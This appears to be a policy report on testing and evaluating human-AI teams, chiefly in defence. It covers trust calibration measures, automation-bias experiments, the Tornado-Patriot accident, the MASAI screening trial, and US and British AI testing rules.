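| | Objectivity of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with users' needs in different conditions |
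| | Utility of information | See whether it helps users complete their tasks |
| | Interpretability of information | See whether users understand it when their workload jumps |
| | Explainability | Measure how explanations affect decisions and the mission |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| | Emergence | Run free-play exercises and follow up unplanned behaviour |
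| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Act | Function allocation | Require the division of tasks as part of the assurance case |
| | Usability | Test the parts during development and the whole in operational tests |
| | Training quality | Assess it on representative users |

An assurance case (in the row on function allocation) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for claims about a system. The last row excludes engineers, contractors and "golden" crews because people who helped build a system or have had unusual practice with it may cope with faults that an ordinary soldier could not handle.

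To check boundary awareness for the lorry program, a tester could give analysts a mix of desert and forest photographs and ask them, before they see any marks, where they expect the program to fail. The tester can then compare their answers with the program's actual failures. This gives much better evidence than asking analysts whether they feel familiar with the program.

The framework is less complete than it appears in the table. The office found no ready-made measures for explainability or emergence, and several other concepts need new questionnaires. The recommended tests also have no pass marks.

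The guidebook also proposes three measures of the team itself: how its members view the situation, how they cooperate, and how they allocate resources, including attention. The Department of Defense wants testers to examine the reasons for decisions as well as the outcomes. For example, an analyst who rejects a false alarm because the vehicle has no wheels has a reason that may work again, unlike an analyst who rejects it to clear a backlog.

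### Measuring calibrated trust

Suppose the analyst and the program have to decide whether each of 1,000 lorries is carrying ammunition or milk. Working alone, the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the program 85 per cent. If their errors are independent, both should be right on 680 lorries, only the program on 170, only the analyst on 120, and neither on 30. Together they would reach 97 per cent if the analyst always picked the right answer when they disagreed, but only 85 per cent, the same as the program alone, if the analyst always deferred to the program.

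It is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. If dust hides the cargo from both the analyst and the program, they will tend to be wrong about the same lorries. If the analyst was wrong about every lorry that the program got wrong, the best possible team score would fall to 85 per cent, however good the analyst was at settling disagreements.

A simple way to measure calibration is to compare how often people follow the system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. It has a weakness, which shows up when five imaginary analysts handle the same 1,000 lorries:

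| How the analyst settles disagreements | Team accuracy | Ends up agreeing with right advice | Ends up agreeing with wrong advice | Corrects own errors | Resists program's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never changes answer | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 82.5% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges fairly well | 90.6% | 96% | 40% | 80% | 75% |
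| Always picks the right answer | 97% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The analyst who never changes an answer gets no benefit from the program, yet agrees with it 60 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong. For the analyst who judges fairly well, the gap is 56 points. The simple comparison would therefore rank the wrong analyst higher, because it cannot separate an analyst who recognised good advice from one who already had the same answer.

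The last two columns avoid this problem by counting only disagreements. Researchers call the first *relative AI reliance*, the share of a person's initial errors that he or she corrects after seeing right advice. The second is *relative self-reliance*, the share of initially right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice. If these shares are a and s, the team gets 680 + 170a + 120s lorries right. To beat the program alone, 170a + 120s must exceed 170. Choosing at random whenever the person and the program disagree gives an average of only 145. An analyst who corrects 80 per cent of his or her errors after right advice must also keep more than 28 per cent of his or her right answers despite wrong advice.

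These measures need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, saw the advice and then answered again. An analyst in the field will often see the photograph with the program's mark already on it, so this kind of test slightly changes the job it measures.

The measures also require a lot of data. A trial with 100 lorries would produce only about 12 cases in which the analyst was initially right and the program was wrong. If the analyst resisted the wrong advice in nine of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for relative self-reliance would run from about 43 to 95 per cent.

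Other common measures are easier to collect but do not show whether reliance was appropriate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it. An analyst who first counts 20 lorries, sees the program's count of 30 and settles on 25 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5 whether or not 25 is closer to the true number.

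Trust questionnaires measure people's attitude towards a system, which may not match how much they rely on it. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust one that their job obliges them to use. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A questionnaire can help explain why an analyst ignored good advice, but a department should not accept a high trust score as evidence of a good team.

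For defence, the published research is more useful for its methods than for its numbers. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. The participants' error rates may be quite different from those of trained analysts whose mistakes could cause deaths.

### Supervisors, teammates and handlers

Supervision is simpler than teaming. The system does the task while a person watches and steps in when necessary. According to Boardman and McNeish, this fails when an enemy jams the link, the system has to react faster than a person can, or there are too many systems for one person to watch. People then have to control the system beforehand by setting limits on what it may do. Testers have to check that the limits are right and that the system stays within them, since nobody will be able to correct the system in time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E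 of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals separately with systems that remove operators or greatly reduce their involvement.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a third role, in which people who use opaque AI in war act as handlers, much as soldiers do with combat dogs. A dog handler cannot explain what goes on in the dog's head but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. AI handlers would be present while the system was learning, see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to "take off the leash" and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, they would help the technicians find out what went wrong.

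Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A dog's mistake affects one place, whereas an error in networked AI can spread to many machines at once. Attachment to robots is another problem. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

The proposal is attractive because it makes someone clearly responsible for knowing a system's faults. But Wood's case for it is philosophical, and his central claim, that familiarity gives handlers reliable "gut feelings", needs testing. A department could compare handlers with ordinary trained users on boundary awareness and relative self-reliance. The proposal would also be hard to apply to a model that a company trained before the armed forces bought it, and a software update could make a handler's instincts out of date.

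Some researchers doubt whether "team" is the right word for much of what is called human-AI teaming. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 54 experiments and found it unclear when an AI stops being a "mere tool" and becomes a teammate. Common definitions require a shared goal, but it is hard to say what sharing a goal with an AI means. In 18 of the experiments, the person's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. A driver does the same with a satnav, which few people would call a teammate. The word may also encourage users to credit a program with judgement or loyalty it lacks.

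Wood replies that the AI does not need to be a real agent for handlers to treat it as a collaborator. He thinks they should do so because it may behave unpredictably, and handling it like a hammer would be risky. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but people can be cautious without the word "teammate", as they are with chainsaws. The Department of Defense has a better reason for keeping the term, which is that responsibilities can now shift between person and machine during a task, and testers need to examine those shifts. The choice of word does not affect accountability in British policy, since JSP 936 leaves responsibility with people.

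The loose terminology makes the research harder to use. Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments into five main types of team, which differ in leadership, communication and dependence, and they question whether findings from one type apply to another. An experiment in which people accept or reject labels on photographs is relevant to the army's analyst, but it is weak evidence about a patrol and a drone that divide up a search area as they go.

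## What trials and accidents show about human-AI teams

People usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. This is mixed support for the Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy, which expected a "multiplier effect" from combining people and machines.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer used programmed criteria rather than a trained model, but the accident is still relevant to AI because it involved a common division of work, in which a machine classifies an object and people decide whether to act.

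Those people had very little information, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. Their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have a full picture of the airspace.

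The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the missile battery had not loaded it. The computer's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of a reply. The missing reply also misled the crew, so their check was not independent of the classification it was supposed to test.

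The inquiry listed many contributing factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the known threat from Iraq. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus the training on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure. The British account is more useful to a tester because it explains why one faulty part was enough to cause the deaths.

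A single accident can show what a test needs to include, though not how often such teams fail. The Patriot would have done well in a trial that used only real anti-radiation missiles. To expose the problem, testers would have needed to send friendly aircraft with transponders that weren't working towards an ordinary crew with poor communications and a minute to decide.

Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not have been safe either. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

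### Experiments on following advice

The largest experiment on this problem in a military setting involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants did five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

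Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

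The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, than the title suggests. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the main measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice from an AI (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and the comparison group had an 18.2 per cent chance (15.0 to 21.3).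 These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot establish that. Members of the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took part three years later. The cadets were also volunteers, and they were students rather than experienced officers.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice, since both groups rejected it in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Measures of calibrated trust that count only disagreements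 between the person and the AI avoid this problem.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The description made little difference to the young people in the public sample. A department would want its officers to pay attention to test evidence, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Officers who respond to such assurances will be misled if the testing did not cover the task they are doing.

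### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size. A positive figure means the team did better.

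The same researchers published a successor in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, such as language models. Its experiments hardly overlap with the earlier ones, yet the pattern is much the same:

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
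| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a figure of +0.53 means that the average team would outscore about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, produced more accurate or higher-quality work on average than the team did.

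The 2024 review found that teaming reduced performance on decisions, where teams chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain (+0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of the government examples, such as identifying lorries or aircraft, are decisions.

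The newer review is larger, but its less favourable finding rests on only the 171 of its 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, that include a measurement of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the most recent models.

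Results also varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so neither average can predict how a particular team will perform. A department that compares assisted staff with unassisted staff will probably find an improvement, but it also needs to test the AI alone to learn whether the staff make the AI's results better or worse. Even if the AI alone scores highest, the department may have legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep a person in charge, but it would then know how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

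### Breast screening

The best evidence for a human-AI team in a real public service comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening supported by AI. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists look for suspicious areas.

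Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results in *The Lancet*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

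An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial mainly tested whether AI support increased the rate of these cancers by more than 20 per cent, a limit the researchers set before the analysis. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening passed because the whole interval was below the limit. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of roughly 11 women between groups of about 53,000 could easily be chance.

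Screening with AI support therefore found more cancers with no more false alarms and less reading work. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because radiologists were treating real patients and the researchers followed the women afterwards. But the trial had no group in which AI read the X-rays alone. Like most of the experiments in the 2026 review, it shows that AI improved on the existing human arrangement but does not show what the radiologists added to the AI.

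The MASAI result also comes from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. In the later comparison of versions, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1 per cent for the older version. Such an update would change which women get a second reader. It looks like an improvement, but the comparison used past examinations and did not test how radiologists would work with the new scores.

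Britain is now running a larger trial called EDITH. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the cost at £10 million and the expected enrolment at nearly 700,000 women, at 30 sites over three years. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000. The trial had been planned to start in April 2025 with five AI systems, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* (2025). The researchers have since tested four for accuracy, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

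EDITH randomly assigns women to one of three groups, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*. The first gets the standard two readers, and the other two get AI-assisted reading, with at least one person looking at every image. Press accounts disagree about how the AI groups differ. NDTV reports that the AI grades images before the specialists in one group and after them in the other. dpa-AFX says NHS experts grade the images first, which leaves the AI's role unclear, so NDTV's version seems more likely. EDITH has no results yet, but if NDTV is right, the trial could show whether it matters if the AI or the specialists go first, which MASAI could not.

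An earlier British study shows why the NHS needs its own trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI alone found 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3 against 95.2 per cent). These detection rates are lower than MASAI's partly because the study followed women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear. When the researchers then ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. A hospital that kept the original threshold would have been using the software under conditions the first test did not cover.

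### The X-62A fighter

A pilot who supervises an AI in a dogfight may have only a second or two to step in, while radiologists can take their time over an image. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested this supervision with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, an AI agent flew it in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

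The AI changed throughout the tests, with DARPA reporting more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights.

The flights showed that a team could revise a machine-learning pilot quickly and fly it under supervision without an accident, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software and no takeovers, the true rate of takeovers could have been as high as 13 per cent per flight. Because the software changed between flights, even that limit does not apply to the final version. The safety pilots were also highly trained testers who were watching for trouble, so the flights do not show how an ordinary squadron pilot would supervise the AI while doing other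 work.

DARPA studied that question separately, in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. Pilots managed a simulated battle on a screen while the autonomy flew the jet, and sensors recorded their physical responses and where they looked. A pilot who keeps glancing up from the screen to check the aircraft presumably trusts the AI less than one who does not. Tracking glances measures what pilots do, unlike a trust questionnaire, but testers also have to compare the glances with how well the AI was flying at the time.

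### When teams gained and when they lost

In the 2024 review, the result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. The team beat both when people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

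Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The two examples fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly. If the pattern holds, a team that benefits from an AI today may be worse off keeping the same arrangement when a much better model arrives. A department would then have to test the team again after a major upgrade.

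Dividing up the work may help. In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the final word. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 review, teams with some division of labour did better, both when compared with people alone and when compared with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division itself may not be the cause. A randomised trial, MASAI, supports one practical example, in which AI decided which X-rays needed a second reader. But the AI also helped people read the X-rays, and the trial cannot separate the gain from that help from the gain from sorting.

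The AI's role also matters in writing. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stayed too close to it.

People also need a way to check the AI without relying on the same information. The Swedish radiologists had the X-ray, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but the Patriot crew had a symbol and the same missing reply that had misled the computer.

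## How a military AI system is tested from design to use

An army that buys the lorry-finding program has to test it several times, because faults can enter at every stage from design to use. The model may lose accuracy when engineers shrink it to fit on a drone. A program that passed its trials in spring may start to fail in autumn, after the enemy changes its camouflage.

The Pentagon divides testing into two main kinds. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 advises government test teams on how to do it. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures. Britain's JSP 936 covers the whole process.

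### Requirements

The requirement "find enemy lorries" is too vague to test. A testable version might require the program to mark at least 95 per cent of lorries, and no more than 5 per cent of other objects, in daylight photographs of desert taken from 1,000 to 3,000 metres. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls for testers to help write such requirements. They should also check that they could run the necessary tests, since a requirement may be testable in principle but need more flights than the budget allows.

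The guidebook recommends involving testers before the army has chosen a design. They can then ask whether enough relevant photographs exist, whether the drone can power and cool the computer, and whether an analyst could do the job the designers have in mind. The Pentagon blames poor feasibility checks for some of its most expensive failed purchases.

Testers should also look at what the contract rewards. The guidebook gives the example of a device that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the supplier is paid for detecting attacks, it will train the model to miss as few attacks as possible, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops cannot use the device.

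Under JSP 936, the requirements must describe the conditions of use and the spread of training and test data. The team must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces, such as labelling an ambulance as an ammunition lorry. Engineers usually cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model, so the Ministry of Defence requires them to show that the training method and data together meet the requirement's intent. But it only recommends that teams state what performance would be acceptable, so a British project could reach the testing stage without a pass mark and still comply.

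### Data

A model trained on bad photographs will learn the wrong patterns, and a test on bad photographs may hide the problem. JSP 936 calls for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the lorry program, accuracy means, among other things, that the photographs are correctly labelled and come from a camera with the same characteristics as the drone's. Teams must also record where the data came from, partly because an enemy could have tampered with them. Synthetic photographs need special care, since a model may pick up on details that people do not notice.

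Both countries require teams to keep separate collections of data for separate purposes, but they use different names for them:

| Use of the data | DoD Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model | Training data | Training data |
| Adjusting the model during development | Validation data | Test data |
| Checking the trained model, with data that developers can see | Test data | Test data |
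| Checking the model independently | Independent test data | Verification data |

When a supplier reports a high score on "test data", it may mean data that its own developers have seen. A score on independent data is better evidence, because the developers could not have adjusted the model to fit that data.

The American manual has stricter rules on independence than JSP 936. Its independent collection must share no items with the others, and testers must keep it from the developers. It must also include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs in new conditions. JSP 936 gives the verification data to a separate team, but only recommends collecting them separately "where possible". Teams may instead split one collection into parts with the same characteristics. If they split a set of desert photographs, for example, the same tyre tracks would appear in every part,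 so the test could not expose a program that relies on them.

### Testing the model

Suppose the program examines 10,000 objects in drone photographs, of which 100 are lorries. It detects 95 per cent of the lorries and wrongly marks 5 per cent of everything else. Testers set out the results in a *confusion matrix*, which compares the program's answers with the truth:

| | Marked as a lorry | Not marked | Total |
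|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Something else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 marks, or about 16 per cent, are right. This share is the program's *precision*. Its *recall* is the share of lorries it finds, which is 95 per cent. The precision is low because there are 99 times as many other objects as lorries, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

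The program is 95 per cent accurate overall, since 9,500 of its 10,000 answers are right, but a useless program that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate. The guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would almost always be right.

Precision also depends on how common lorries are in the test. If half of the 10,000 objects were lorries, 95 per cent of the same program's marks would be correct. JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in the data so that the model learns to recognise them. Testers then have to recalculate precision for the mix of objects that analysts will actually see.

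Whether 16 per cent is good enough depends on the job. If an analyst takes 20 seconds to check each object, checking the 590 marks takes a little over three hours, whereas checking all 10,000 objects would take more than 55. The program is therefore a useful filter even though most of its marks are wrong, but it would be disastrous to fire a missile at each mark automatically.

Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed lorries. For half of the marks to be right without the system missing more lorries, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Developers often combine precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which treats the two as equally important. The Department of Defense warns that commanders rarely see them as equally important, so testers should ask commanders which mistakes they can tolerate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025)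 cautioned that technical scores may not directly reflect performance in operations.

### Why testers cannot cover everything

Testers of a new aircraft fly it at selected speeds and heights and estimate how it will behave in between. This works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and the testers know from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. A trained model, by contrast, may give opposite answers to two photographs that look the same to a person, and no theory predicts where this will happen. According to the guidebook, the failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of use and not just near the edges. The model could therefore pass at every point the testers chose and still fail between them.

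This is an important reason why the Pentagon considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers cannot solve the problem by inspecting the model, because a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a person usually cannot interpret a single parameter on its own. They may also be unable to repeat a failure, since a second flight over the same lorry will produce slightly different pixels. Developers also change models so quickly that some results are out of date before testing ends.

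The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can measure the average on a representative sample of photographs, and they search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. They might take a photograph that the program handles correctly, try small changes to it, keep the version that makes the program least certain, and start again from there. This search can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

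Simulation lets testers try thousands of situations, including some that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Its flaws matter particularly for AI, because a simulated desert that looks perfect to a person may lack some detail of real sand that affects the model. Testers can compare the simulation with live flights, but the Department of Defense notes that this cannot validate it for conditions where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

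### Proofs and runtime monitors

Formal methods can cover some of the inputs that tests miss by proving that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. For example, an engineer might prove that the program will still mark the lorry in a particular photograph if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1 per cent. The proof covers far more variations than anyone could test, but it applies only to that photograph and its near-copies. It can't be extended to every photograph that contains a lorry because nobody can define that set mathematically.

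Network size also limits formal verification. The guidebook cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. A network of that size is useful for some safety-critical jobs but is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the small differences can add up. Formal methods are easier to apply to the ordinary software around the model. For instance, an engineer could prove that the component that prepares photographs always passes them on in the right format.

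Engineers can use *runtime assurance* to try to catch failures during use that testers did not find beforehand. For each input, a monitor selects either the trained model or a simpler, more dependable alternative. The monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output is unusual, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer. For the lorry program, the alternative could be to send the unmarked photograph to the analyst.

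Such a monitor makes mistakes too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. The analyst then has to search 135 photographs without help, and the program still handles 10 unfamiliar ones that it should not. The Department of Defense wants testers to check how well the monitor recognises trouble, whether the switch happens in time, and whether the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, testers also need to consider tiredness and reaction time. A monitor can make a system much more robust, but it adds to the testing.

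### Integration and tests with users

Engineers next connect the model to the drone, the radio link and the analyst's screen. They may have to compress the model to run on a small computer, and the American manual requires testers to consider how this affects performance. It also requires them to evaluate a system's models together. If one model finds 95 per cent of lorries and a second correctly identifies the cargo of 90 per cent of those, the system gets about 86 per cent of all lorries right. JSP 936 requires a team that tests the AI in a different system from the one that will go into service to analyse the differences and deal with any problems they cause.

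Operational testers then assess whether users can do their job with the whole system. The manual requires them to test whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual therefore requires some of the human-systems tests that the guidebook only recommends. Testers must also examine the instructions that users receive, because a warning, for example about forests, only helps if users read it.

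Separate tests check how well the system withstands attack. They must include poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model.

The manual suits the lorry program well because it concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples. The version issued in December 2024 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense said it would add them when the test procedures were more mature. Most of the guidebook's advice on generative AI is also left to later editions. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to help commanders with targeting and other decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Agents usually run on language models, so the 2024 manual probably has no procedure for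 testing them.

### The decision to deploy

Testers supply evidence, but someone else usually decides whether it is good enough. The Pentagon calls the formal approval of a model for a specific use *accreditation*, and each part of the department decides who can grant it. When the guidebook came out, none of the armed services had published procedures for accrediting machine-learning models. Without a common rule, two services could have reached different decisions from the same confusion matrix.

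Given these results, an army could reasonably let trained analysts use the lorry program on daylight photographs of desert if they had time to check the marks. The results would not justify using the program in a forest or firing at whatever it marked. JSP 936 requires the project to define these approved conditions clearly.

The Ministry of Defence says that AI will be too risky for some applications because teams cannot get enough assurance, and that teams must not use it in those cases. But it refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on the job itself. This is sensible for the lorry program, which is safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of officials who may be under pressure to deliver.

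JSP 936 therefore adds some oversight from outside the project. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year, the organisation's board must also send one of the ministry's top civil servants a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Bought-in AI must meet the same standard as AI the ministry develops. If a supplier cannot provide enough evidence, the project team may have to do additional checks itself.

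### Extra rules for autonomous weapons

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires two additional reviews for certain autonomous weapons. The current version, from 2023, replaced one from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but reviewers must decide what is appropriate. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

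The first review takes place before formal development. As the guidebook describes it, a panel must verify that the design:

- allows commanders and operators to exercise that judgement
- completes an attack within the time that the commander intended, or else stops or gets further orders
- takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets
- comes with plans for realistic tests, including possible enemy action, that are thorough enough for the harm that a mistaken attack could do

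The second review, before the weapon enters service, checks that the testing was adequate and complete. It also requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is useful for AI because testers cannot expect to find every fault in advance. The rules can be waived, however, and the US defence act for the 2026 financial year has a section on notification of waivers under the directive, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records.

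The directive probably does not cover the lorry program as long as an analyst decides what to report and the program has no connection to a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this kind of boundary is out of date. It would count software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. On that view, the Pentagon would have to consider what the army does with the program's marks before deciding that the directive does not apply.

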